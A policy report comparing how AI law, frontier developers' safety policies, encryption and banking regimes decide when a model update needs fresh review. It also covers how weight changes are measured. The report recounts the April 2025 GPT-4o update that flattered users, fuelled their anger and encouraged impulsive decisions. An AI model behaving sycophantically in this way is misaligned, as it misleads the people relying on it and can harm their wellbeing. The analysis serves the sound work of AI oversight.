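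### The original developer's own updates

The one-third limit doesn't apply to the original developer's updates. The Commission explains that developers distil, compress and merge models repeatedly, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A dividing line is also less necessary because the developer already has a provider's duties and keeps them through every update.

The developer's updates do count towards the threshold for the systemic-risk class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission expects developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and each update adds 5 × 10²³. The second update brings the total to exactly 10²⁵ and the third takes it over, so the developer must then notify the Commission, even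 though the third update was no larger than the others. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument that its model is an exception, the developer must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

The Act requires continuous risk assessment for models in the systemic-risk class, which may include more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The July 2025 version requires a developer to update its safety report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities after further training, and access to new tools. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new report and a full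 risk assessment before releasing the changed version.

The Code also generally requires developers to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they can define by elapsed time, compute or stage of development. The Code covers new tools as well as new training, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and the Code sets no numerical threshold for this.

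### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, more explicitly leaves the judgement to developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

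New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and treats modified models in broadly the same way as California's law.

California's law doesn't prescribe a method for identifying a significant change, so developers can choose a measure that suits their technology, and outsiders can read and criticise the choice. A developer could use a weight-change threshold, for example. However, two companies can treat the same update differently, and a company that wants fewer reports can set a high threshold for significance.

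### Defining a material change by its outcomes

Under Caputo's 2026 proposal, US government agencies would define a "material model change" by shifts in the decisions people receive. A new system prompt could therefore count as a material change, just as retraining could, if it changed who gets benefits.

If the agency measured outcomes only by the approval rate, it could miss changes in individual decisions. Suppose an old and a new model each approve 6,000 of the same 10,000 applications, but the new one refuses 800 people whom the old one approved and approves 800 others instead. The approval rate is 60% both times, yet 1,600 people, or 16%, get a different decision. To detect this, the agency would need to run both versions on the same applications and compare the decisions case by case. It should also compare results for different groups, because the 800 people newly refused might mostly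 be disabled or elderly.

Agencies can readily do this because they hold past applications and their models inform clear yes-or-no decisions. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of outcomes, because the same model may write code for one customer and summarise medical records for another.

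## Do other regulated products use numerical limits on change?

At least two regimes outside medicine and AI law set numerical limits on how much a reviewed product can change before it needs another full review. The US and Canadian programme that approves encryption products has limited the share of security features that a minor update can alter. EU banking rules limit how far a change to a bank's risk model can lower the bank's calculated risk. A weight-change threshold would be more like the encryption limit, because it would measure changes to the product itself rather than to its results.

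### Encryption modules and the 30% limit

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys in a product such as a phone or network router. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An accredited laboratory tests each module against a standard called FIPS 140, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report.

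Under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, the review of an updated module depended on what the update affected. If it affected nothing relevant to security, the laboratory confirmed this in a letter and the existing certificate stayed in force. If it affected some security features, the module could go through a shorter "revalidation", provided it was still similar to the original. The update could make only minor changes to the module's security policy and its model of operating states, and NIST's guidance limited it to altering "less than 30%" of the security-relevant features. A larger update needed a full validation.

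The 30% figure is imprecise because NIST gives examples of security-relevant features, such as ports, security functions and the module's physical boundary, but no formula for counting them. NIST also warns that the share of features an update affects is different from the number of test requirements it affects, so an update can affect many requirements and still be minor, or affect few and exceed 30%. In NIST's sample report, about 20 requirements appear only because they refer to the module's security policy, which has a new version. The laboratory therefore had to argue in writing that an update was below 30%, and the programme could disagree and demand a full report.

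Even when an update was below the limit, the laboratory retested every requirement it affected and ran a standard set of regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. This retesting matters more for security than the percentage does. For example, an update that alters only the random number generator in a module with 20 security features changes 5% of the features, but a flaw in the generator could make every key the module produces easier to guess.

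NIST also created a faster route with no percentage limit. A vendor can use it to fix a publicly listed vulnerability if the update makes no other security-relevant changes. The programme then normally removes the vulnerable version from the certificate. The faster route reduces the risk that a review rule will delay urgent repairs.

The programme is much stricter about changes by customers. If a user makes any change to a validated module, however small, the validation no longer applies. Under the EU's compute threshold, by contrast, outsiders can make fairly large modifications to a general-purpose AI model before they take on a provider's duties.

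### What the newer encryption standard requires

NIST closed the 30% route under FIPS 140-2 after 22 September 2021, except for vendors with an approved extension. The newer standard, FIPS 140-3, mostly sorts updates by type. The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists 12 kinds of submission, including separate ones for rebranded modules, new operating environments, vulnerability fixes and changes to the physical enclosure. An update that fits none of the shorter routes needs full validation as a new module.

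The 30% limit may still apply to the manual's general "Update" route. The *FIPS newsletter* (2020) from atsec, a company that tests modules, described a renamed maintenance route with the same limit, but it was published almost five years before this edition of the manual.

The route for changes that don't affect security has no percentage limit. The vendor documents what it changed, for example by comparing the old and new source code, and the laboratory independently verifies this. A large rewrite could qualify if it had no effect on security, while a one-line edit to a security function would not.

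If a different laboratory tested the original module, the new laboratory must first confirm that the version it received is identical to the validated one. It must also check that the update contains no other changes, even accidental ones. For an AI model, comparing weights would suit this task well because it would show whether two versions were identical and, if not, which parts differed.

### Bank models and the fall in calculated risk

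Banks must hold capital, mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to their risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the total of a bank's loans and other assets, each scaled by its risk. Many large banks calculate the scaling with their own models, which supervisors must approve. A bank has a financial reason to change its model, because rating the same loans as safer lets it hold less capital.

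EU Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to these models into three groups. Some need a supervisor's approval, others need two months' notice, and the rest need notice only after the bank has made them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed a revision in March 2026 that the European Commission must adopt before it takes effect.

Under the EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), a change needs approval if it lowers risk-weighted assets by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group, or by at least 15% for the loans and other assets that the model covers. A smaller fall of at least 5% for those assets requires two months' notice, during which supervisors can challenge the bank's classification of the change. The 5% figure was already in *Changes to the IRB approach not considered material* (2014),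 an article of the original regulation.

To find the fall for one model, the bank applies the old and new versions to the same assets at the same date and calculates:

(risk-weighted assets before − risk-weighted assets after) ÷ risk-weighted assets before

Holding the assets constant separates the model's effect from the effect of new lending. For the group limit, the bank divides the same difference by the whole group's risk-weighted assets.

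Suppose a bank has €100 billion in risk-weighted assets. Its mortgage model accounts for €8 billion of this and its corporate lending model for €40 billion.

| Change to the model's risk-weighted assets | Fall for that model | Fall for the whole bank | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages: €8 billion to €7.8 billion | 2.5% | 0.2% | Notify the supervisor afterwards |
| Mortgages: €8 billion to €7.4 billion | 7.5% | 0.6% | Give two months' notice |
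| Mortgages: €8 billion to €6.8 billion | 15% | 1.2% | Get approval |
| Corporate loans: €40 billion to €38.4 billion | 4% | 1.6% | Get approval |

The corporate model changes by only 4%, but it covers so much lending that the change exceeds the limit for the whole bank. The largest mortgage change would cut risk-weighted assets by €1.2 billion, which would let the bank hold €96 million less capital at the basic minimum requirement of 8%.

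For changes to an existing model, these limits apply only when the change reduces the capital a bank must hold. A change that made the same loans look much riskier wouldn't exceed any of them, because the bank would have to hold more capital. The FDA's test for medical devices covers changes for better or worse, so a significant improvement can also need a new review.

### What the banking limits miss

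The EBA considered relying on the numerical limits alone but estimated that this would have cut the number of changes classed as material over the previous three years by about 70%, a reduction it called unwarranted. Lower limits wouldn't have solved the problem, because they would mostly have caught changes that didn't merit a supervisor's attention. The draft therefore keeps a short list of changes that need approval whatever their effect on risk-weighted assets, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network.

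One reason for the list is that the effects of a fundamental change may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle. Two models could produce the same total for today's loans but very different totals in a recession. Tests of an AI model's behaviour have a similar weakness because they cover only the inputs that the reviewer tries.

Changes can also cancel out in the total, as they can in an approval rate, for example if a new model rates small firms as safer and large firms as riskier. The EBA would require approval for a change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers or distributes them across risk grades, but each bank would decide how to measure this and where to set the limit.

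The EBA is more specific about changes to the definition of default, which determines when a bank treats a borrower as having failed to repay. The bank counts every borrower whose classification changes, in either direction, and divides that count by the number of defaults before the change. Suppose 1,000 borrowers were in default, and a new definition adds 60 and removes 60 others. The total is still 1,000, but the ratio is 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%. Each bank sets its own limit on this ratio, because the EBA thought banks' models and portfolios varied too much for a single limit.

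The EBA acknowledges that the existing rules require approval for too many changes, and banks reported that approval had sometimes taken several years. The approval process delayed improvements to the models and left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves. The draft rules would let more changes through without approval, and the EBA accepts that this means tolerating more risk.

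Some banks and industry groups also asked for lighter treatment of routine retraining, partly because they thought the rules might discourage machine learning. The EBA kept every model update within the rules, although banks can normally add the latest year of data and give notice afterwards. It also recommended that banks examine why a machine learning model needs frequent updates, because credit risk usually changes slowly. That reasoning doesn't apply to language models, which developers often update to add skills.

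### US banking guidance and generative AI

US banking agencies set no numerical limit on model changes in their general guidance on models. The main document from 2011 was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on managing model risk, until the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when and how a bank should validate a model.

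Under the guidance, the depth of validation depends on a model's importance, which is based on its purpose and how much business it affects. A change to a model that helps determine capital would therefore deserve more scrutiny than a similar change to a minor marketing model. If the need is urgent, a bank can use a model before validation is complete, but it should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

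SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving, but covers other forms of AI. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, has the same exclusion. Banks must decide for themselves which controls suit the excluded systems, including when a supplier's update to a language model needs a new validation. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones.

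### Impact analysis without a percentage

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A developer that updates a certified product can apply for "assurance continuity", which extends the certificate to the new version. The developer submits an impact analysis describing each change and how it affects the evidence behind the certificate. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the product's record. A major change requires a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results.

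UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software, including updates sent over the air. The carmaker must assess whether each update affects systems covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official approval of its design. An update to the brakes could affect those systems, while one to the music player might not. If an update would take the vehicle outside its approval, the carmaker must get the approval extended or get a new one. Otherwise it records its assessment and releases the update. Authorities also inspect the carmaker's process for managing updates.

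Both regimes depend on engineers being able to trace what a change does. An engineer can often work out which functions use a particular line of braking software, but can't reliably do the same for a changed weight in a large language model, so the model's developer would have to base much of its impact analysis on tests.

### Counting changes or measuring results

The number of weights an update changes may not reflect its effect on a bank's risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank retrains a neural network that predicts defaults. Every weight changes, but risk-weighted assets fall by only 2% for the loans the model covers and by less than 1.5% for the whole bank. If the change isn't on the EBA's lists, the bank only needs to notify its supervisor afterwards. The bank then edits a single number that scales all the predicted default rates, and risk-weighted assets fall by 15%. This edit needs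 approval, although a limit on the number of changed weights would have allowed it and blocked the retraining.

This is a reason to measure results where regulators can agree on which results matter. Bank supervisors have one quantity that determines how much capital a bank must hold, and they know that the main danger is a fall in that quantity, but general-purpose AI models have no equivalent measure.

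The encryption limit is the closest precedent for a weight-change threshold, but it offers only partial support. It counts features that experts have already identified as relevant to security, whereas a simple weight measure treats all parts of a model alike. Updates below the encryption limit still go through retesting, so the precedent supports using a weight-change threshold to decide how much testing an update needs, but not to skip testing.

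### Keeping changes below the limit

Any numerical limit gives firms a reason to design changes that stay just below it. EU banking rules have banned splitting one material change into several smaller ones since 2014, and the EBA's draft gives more detail on which changes banks must assess together. These rules show that regulators consider splitting a risk, but not how often banks have tried it.

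The EBA's draft has other safeguards against banks classifying changes to suit themselves. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the strictest category that might apply, and an independent team within the bank must review the choice. The bank must also notify its supervisor before it removes certain tests of a model's performance or makes them easier to pass.

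## How do AI developers and platforms decide which updates get a full evaluation?

The largest AI developers mostly consider whether an update makes a model much more capable of causing severe harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic used to decide this partly with a numerical cutoff, but it now relies on its own judgement, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. None of the three appears to have published a weight-change threshold. App stores often don't detect an update because the model usually runs on a server, not inside the app.

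### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary policy that it revises regularly. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. The model needed a new comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable", which meant that at least one of two things had happened:

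- Effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judging by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompting, had accumulated.

A model below both limits needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order an assessment.

Effective compute expresses a model's test performance as an amount of training compute. Models tend to improve along a fairly predictable curve as developers train them with more compute. If effective compute rises K-fold, the model has improved as much as the old model would have with K times as much training compute.

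Suppose the last fully assessed model scored 60% on coding and science tests, and the curve shows that four times the training compute would have raised its score to 70%. A new model that scores 70% has four times the effective compute, even if Anthropic only doubled the actual compute and got the rest of the gain from a better training method. Despite its name, effective compute is closer to a behavioural trigger than to a limit on training input, because it is inferred from test scores. The EU's one-third rule for outside modifiers counts only the operations used, so it would not count the gain from the better method.

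The curve describes models after pretraining, the long first stage of training. Anthropic had no metric for what fine-tuning and better prompting added afterwards, so it counted calendar time instead. This was crude, because six months of light adjustments counted the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning. But it guaranteed that a model under continuous development would eventually get a full assessment, regardless of its automated test results.

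Both limits were measured from the last comprehensive assessment, so small gains added up. If each new version had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have about 3.4 times as much as the last assessed version. The fourth would have about 5.1 times as much and would require an assessment.

A comprehensive assessment was supposed to take about a month. Anthropic tested versions of the model without the safety training that might hide dangerous abilities, and it forecast how much further training would improve the results before the next assessment. These steps gave the rule some margin for updates that would not get a full assessment.

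Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently but less thoroughly. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and said the delay had improved their quality.

### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December. Under this version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it judges that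 an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish the analysis.

An update that Anthropic doesn't consider significantly more capable could be in use for almost seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it. Each report must cover the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so it can leave out an update released the day after that date, and the next report might be published six months later. Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe a model's testing, when it releases new models, so a model that isn't covered in a Risk Report may still have been tested.

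The new approach covers more kinds of risk than the fourfold rule, which focused on better performance. Risk Reports also discuss how models tend to behave, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider this coverage of internal models a meaningful step forward and note that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

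The drawback is that nobody can say in advance what "significantly more capable" means. The fourfold rule was never fully objective, since Anthropic chose the tests, drew the curve and called the concept an open research question, and outsiders couldn't calculate the figure. But the rule gave Anthropic's staff a fixed point at which they had to act, and a company in a hurry to release a model will find it easier to reinterpret an adjective than a number. Williams and Freund make the related complaint that the new reports still rely largely on the company reporting on itself. Independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

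Anthropic's evaluations already relied partly on judgement before the rewrite. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A precise trigger for a full evaluation is less useful when the result of that evaluation depends on judgement.

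### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that the company's existing safeguards reports don't address. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes make the earlier reports inapplicable. Such a change can trigger an evaluation even if the model's weights stay the same.

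OpenAI includes incremental updates and distilled models in its full evaluations only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a fine-tuned, distilled or quantised version of a model below the "High" capability level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. This rule is somewhat circular, because a developer usually finds out about an unexpected increase by testing for it. OpenAI intends its automated evaluations to make frequent testing practical, and it reserves slower methods, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), for cases that need more evidence. A group of OpenAI leaders decides unclear cases.

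OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that covers its legal duties in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update the EU safety reports on its most capable models. It also says that it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, which is not a promise to test every update.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit test for updates. Under version 3.1 of its policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), every new frontier model gets a full assessment of its dangerous capabilities before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another assessment only if it meets two conditions:

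1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

To check the first condition, the company compares various fine-tuned versions of the model with the last version that had a full assessment. It considers general benchmark scores and the model's origin, size and the kinds of input it handles. To check the second, it may run a shortened set of the tests used in the full assessment. A model that became much better at translating poetry might meet the first condition but not the second.

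Under this rule, two versions are the same model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Years of fine-tuning could therefore produce only "later versions" of one model, each of which would get another full assessment only if it met both conditions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, praises the April 2026 revision but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

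### The dispute over GPT-4.1

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. The company said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at coding, but OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing a company has done, and that companies decide for themselves when to publish them.

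OpenAI's reasoning is sound for some risks. If a company has already judged a stronger model too weak to help with a biological weapon, a weaker one is unlikely to be more dangerous in that respect. But a less capable model can still refuse fewer harmful requests, invent more facts or flatter its users more, and comparing its capabilities with those of the company's other models doesn't show whether it will. California's law has since narrowed companies' discretion by requiring a transparency report for every new model above its compute threshold, even if the company has a stronger one.

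### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than two weeks after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI made a change to GPT-4o that it considered minor, then had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review in unusual detail.

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI's engineers typically tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in one new model and evaluated it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

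The combined model went through several checks before its release:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skills such as maths and coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
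| Conversations with expert testers | How the model came across in practice | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

The testers' doubts were vague. Some worried about a change in tone and style, but none had been asked to look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed this risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' feeling that something was wrong, and launched the update.

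The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a possible danger to mental health. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

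OpenAI initially said that changes which had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

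For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer 2 extra points. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 3 points higher, so each change passes its own test. But all three together put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Developers therefore need to test the combination, but that wasn't enough here. OpenAI evaluated the combined model and still missed the problem because its tests measured other things. More testing of the same kind, including an evaluation for biological or cyber risks, would probably have missed it too. OpenAI's account doesn't include the size of the weight change, so it's unclear whether a threshold would have stopped the update. Even if one had, the extra review would have helped only if it included a test for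 sycophancy or gave more influence to the testers who had doubts.

### OpenAI's new launch rules

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

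OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. After concluding that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. That conclusion is a reason not to let any update skip behavioural review because it looks minor. However, OpenAI did not promise a full system card for every update, so its rule amounts to some behavioural review for all updates and a complete public account for major releases.

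These promises came from the company that had made the mistake, and they let the company decide how much a tester's unease should count. But they do address the weakness exposed by the case, which was that the company paid too little attention to behaviour outside the familiar categories of severe harm.

### Dated versions and moving names

Businesses that build products on a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the developer's servers. Their software specifies the model by name, and the type of name determines whether they receive updates automatically. On OpenAI's API, for example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one dated version, while "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently recommends under that name. Choosing the dated name is called version pinning.

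Pinning gives the customer time to test a new version before switching. It also keeps old faults in place, so a customer who pins a version with a security weakness has to remember to switch. Pinning only postpones the decision, because developers eventually retire old versions. A customer who skips four updates and then has to accept the fifth gets all five sets of changes at once.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service has offered customers three settings for OpenAI models: move to each new default version automatically, stay on the current version until Microsoft retires it, or refuse automatic upgrades altogether. With the last setting, the customer's product stops working on the retirement date unless someone has chosen a replacement. That is inconvenient, but it suits a hospital better than a silent upgrade because it forces someone to make a decision.

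Users have to trust the supplier that a model with a dated name hasn't changed, and the name may not cover filters or other surrounding software. Openly released models are easier to check. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing them, keeps a history of changes to each model's files, so a user can download a specific revision and verify that it matches the approved copy. People who use a chatbot through a consumer app generally can't choose a dated version.

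### What app-store review can see

Apple reviews each new version of an iPhone app before it appears in the App Store. The developer submits a package containing the app's code, and Apple's reviewers check it against the store's guidelines. In most chatbot apps, this code displays the chat window and sends the user's messages to a model on a server. The developer can replace that model without changing the package, and so without submitting a new version for Apple to review.

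Apple's guidelines restrict apps from downloading code that adds or changes features, but a remote model's answers are text, not code. The guidelines do make developers responsible for the chatbots they offer, so Apple can act on complaints after a model changes and remove the app if the new model produces prohibited content. Google Play similarly requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output from inside the app.

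Models that run on the phone itself are only slightly more visible. A developer who ships new weights inside the app package has to submit an update, but the reviewer tries out the app without comparing the new weights with the old ones. Apple's developer tools also let an app download a new model after installation.

Apple's "expedited review" moves an app up the review queue without shortening the review itself. Developers can request it for an urgent bug fix or a release timed to an event, and the app still has to meet the same guidelines. Another Apple policy is closer to what this report means by expedited review. Since 2020, Apple has generally let bug fixes for existing apps go ahead despite a breach of the guidelines, unless the breach raises legal or safety issues, and the developer can correct it in the next submission. Neither policy depends on how much a model has changed.

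### When an approved tool changes

A hospital, school or government agency that approves an AI tool normally bases its decision on tests of one version. If the supplier then updates the model, the institution remains responsible for how it uses the tool, but its test results may no longer apply. It may not know about the update. OpenAI released and withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update in less than a week, and most approval committees meet less often than that.

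An institution's best chance to deal with model updates is before it signs the contract, when it can ask for a dated version, notice of changes to the model and the surrounding system, and a period when the old and new versions are both available for comparison. A large health service may get these terms, but a single school using a standard subscription probably won't, so it has to rely on public release notes and its own checks.

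Those checks can be fairly simple. For example, a hospital that approves a tool for summarising discharge letters can keep a set of test letters and the summaries that its doctors accepted. It can then run the same letters again after each announced update, and at regular intervals in case of unannounced ones. The set has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If an update makes the tool leave out an important drug in 1% of summaries, a test on 100 letters has about a 37% chance of containing no such error. With 500 letters, the chance falls below 1%.

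The institution should also decide in advance what will trigger re-approval, because an update that the supplier calls minor may not be minor for every customer. A slightly warmer tone, for example, could matter a great deal in a counselling service.

Research ethics boards already have a procedure for minor changes, called expedited review. Under US federal rules on research with human participants, the chair or another experienced board member can use it to approve a minor change to an approved study without a meeting of the full board. Researchers can't normally make a change before the board approves it, except to protect participants from an immediate hazard. This works when the researchers control the change. But if a study of a mental health chatbot uses a model name that the supplier can switch to a newer version, the supplier can change the treatment halfway through without the researchers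 or the board making any decision. A board can reduce this risk by requiring the researchers to use a dated version for the length of the study and to plan what they will do if the supplier retires it early.

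## How is the size of a weight change measured?

Applying a weight-change threshold requires a formula for the distance between two versions of a model. The common formulas often give different answers about which of two updates is larger. They also predict changes in behaviour poorly, because the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size.

### Five measures

In the formulas below, wᵢ is one of the reference version's n weights and Δᵢ is the amount by which the update changed it.

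- Share of weights altered: the number of weights for which Δᵢ isn't zero, divided by n.
- Relative Euclidean distance: √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²) ÷ √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). This treats the weights as coordinates and expresses the straight-line distance moved as a fraction of their original length.
- Largest single change: the biggest Δᵢ, ignoring its sign.
- Distance layer by layer: the relative Euclidean distance, calculated separately for each layer.
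- Rank of the difference: a layer's weights form a matrix, or grid of numbers, and so do the changes to them. The rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to the grid of changes, where each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

Suppose a model has a million weights, each either 1 or −1, arranged in 100 layers of 100 × 100. Three very different updates could each move its weights by a relative distance of 1%.

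| Update | Share altered | Relative distance | Largest change | Distance in the most-changed layer | Rank in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight changes by 10 | 0.0001% | 1% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Every weight in one layer moves up or down by 0.1 at random | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 10% | About 100 |
| Every weight in the model moves up or down by 0.01 at random | 100% | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | About 100 |

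A 5% limit on the share of weights altered would block only the update that touches the whole model, which is also the only update that would pass a 5% limit on how far the weights in any one layer move.

Each layer works on the output of the one before, so changes in successive layers compound. For this reason, *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) bases its measure on the relative change in each layer rather than on one distance for the whole model.

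### Low-rank adapters

The measures disagree especially widely for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small extra matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as the original matrix, W₀. Merging this product into W₀ gives W = W₀ + BA.

A rank-8 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix consists of two smaller matrices, B (4096 × 8) and A (8 × 4096), whose product BA is added to the original matrix. B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, which is 0.39% of the original matrix's 16.8 million. But each entry of BA is a sum of eight products, so merging the adapter can change every entry of the original matrix. The update is therefore small when measured by file size or by rank (8 out of a possible 4,096), but it can reach 100% when measured by the share of weights changed.

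Reinforcement learning can produce the opposite pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning typically changed only about 5–30% of a model's weights. Yet in the four models for which the paper reported rank, the matrices of weight changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

A low-rank change can still have a large effect on some inputs because it is concentrated in a few directions. If a rank-1 change and a random full-rank change to a 4096 × 4096 matrix have equal Euclidean length, the rank-1 change can shift the layer's output about 32 times as far, when each is measured on the input it affects most.

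Reviewers also cannot determine the size of a weight change from A and B alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that developers multiply BA by α ÷ r, where r is the rank and α is a setting they choose. At rank 8, raising α from 8 to 64 makes the weight change eight times as large, even if A and B stay the same. A weight measure should therefore use the scaled and merged result.

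### Different weights, same model

Very different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might calculate f(x) = a·relu(b·x), where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With a = 2 and b = 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. With a = 0.2 and b = 30, it also gives 6, and the outputs match for every other input. But the distance between the two weight vectors is √(1.8² + 27²), or about 27.1, which is 7.5 times the length of the original vector (3.6).

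In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of symmetry to build equivalent models whose weights have very different geometry. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that there are ways to do this besides rescaling. An engineer can also reorder the neurons in a layer, as long as each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing connections. If the neurons' weights are unrelated to one another, a thorough shuffle moves the layer's weight vector by about 1.4 times its original length without changing the output.

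Language models have similar symmetries. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, reordered the attention heads (parallel units that relate words in a text to one another) in one layer of a small Qwen model. They also rotated some of the weight matrices without changing the model's function.

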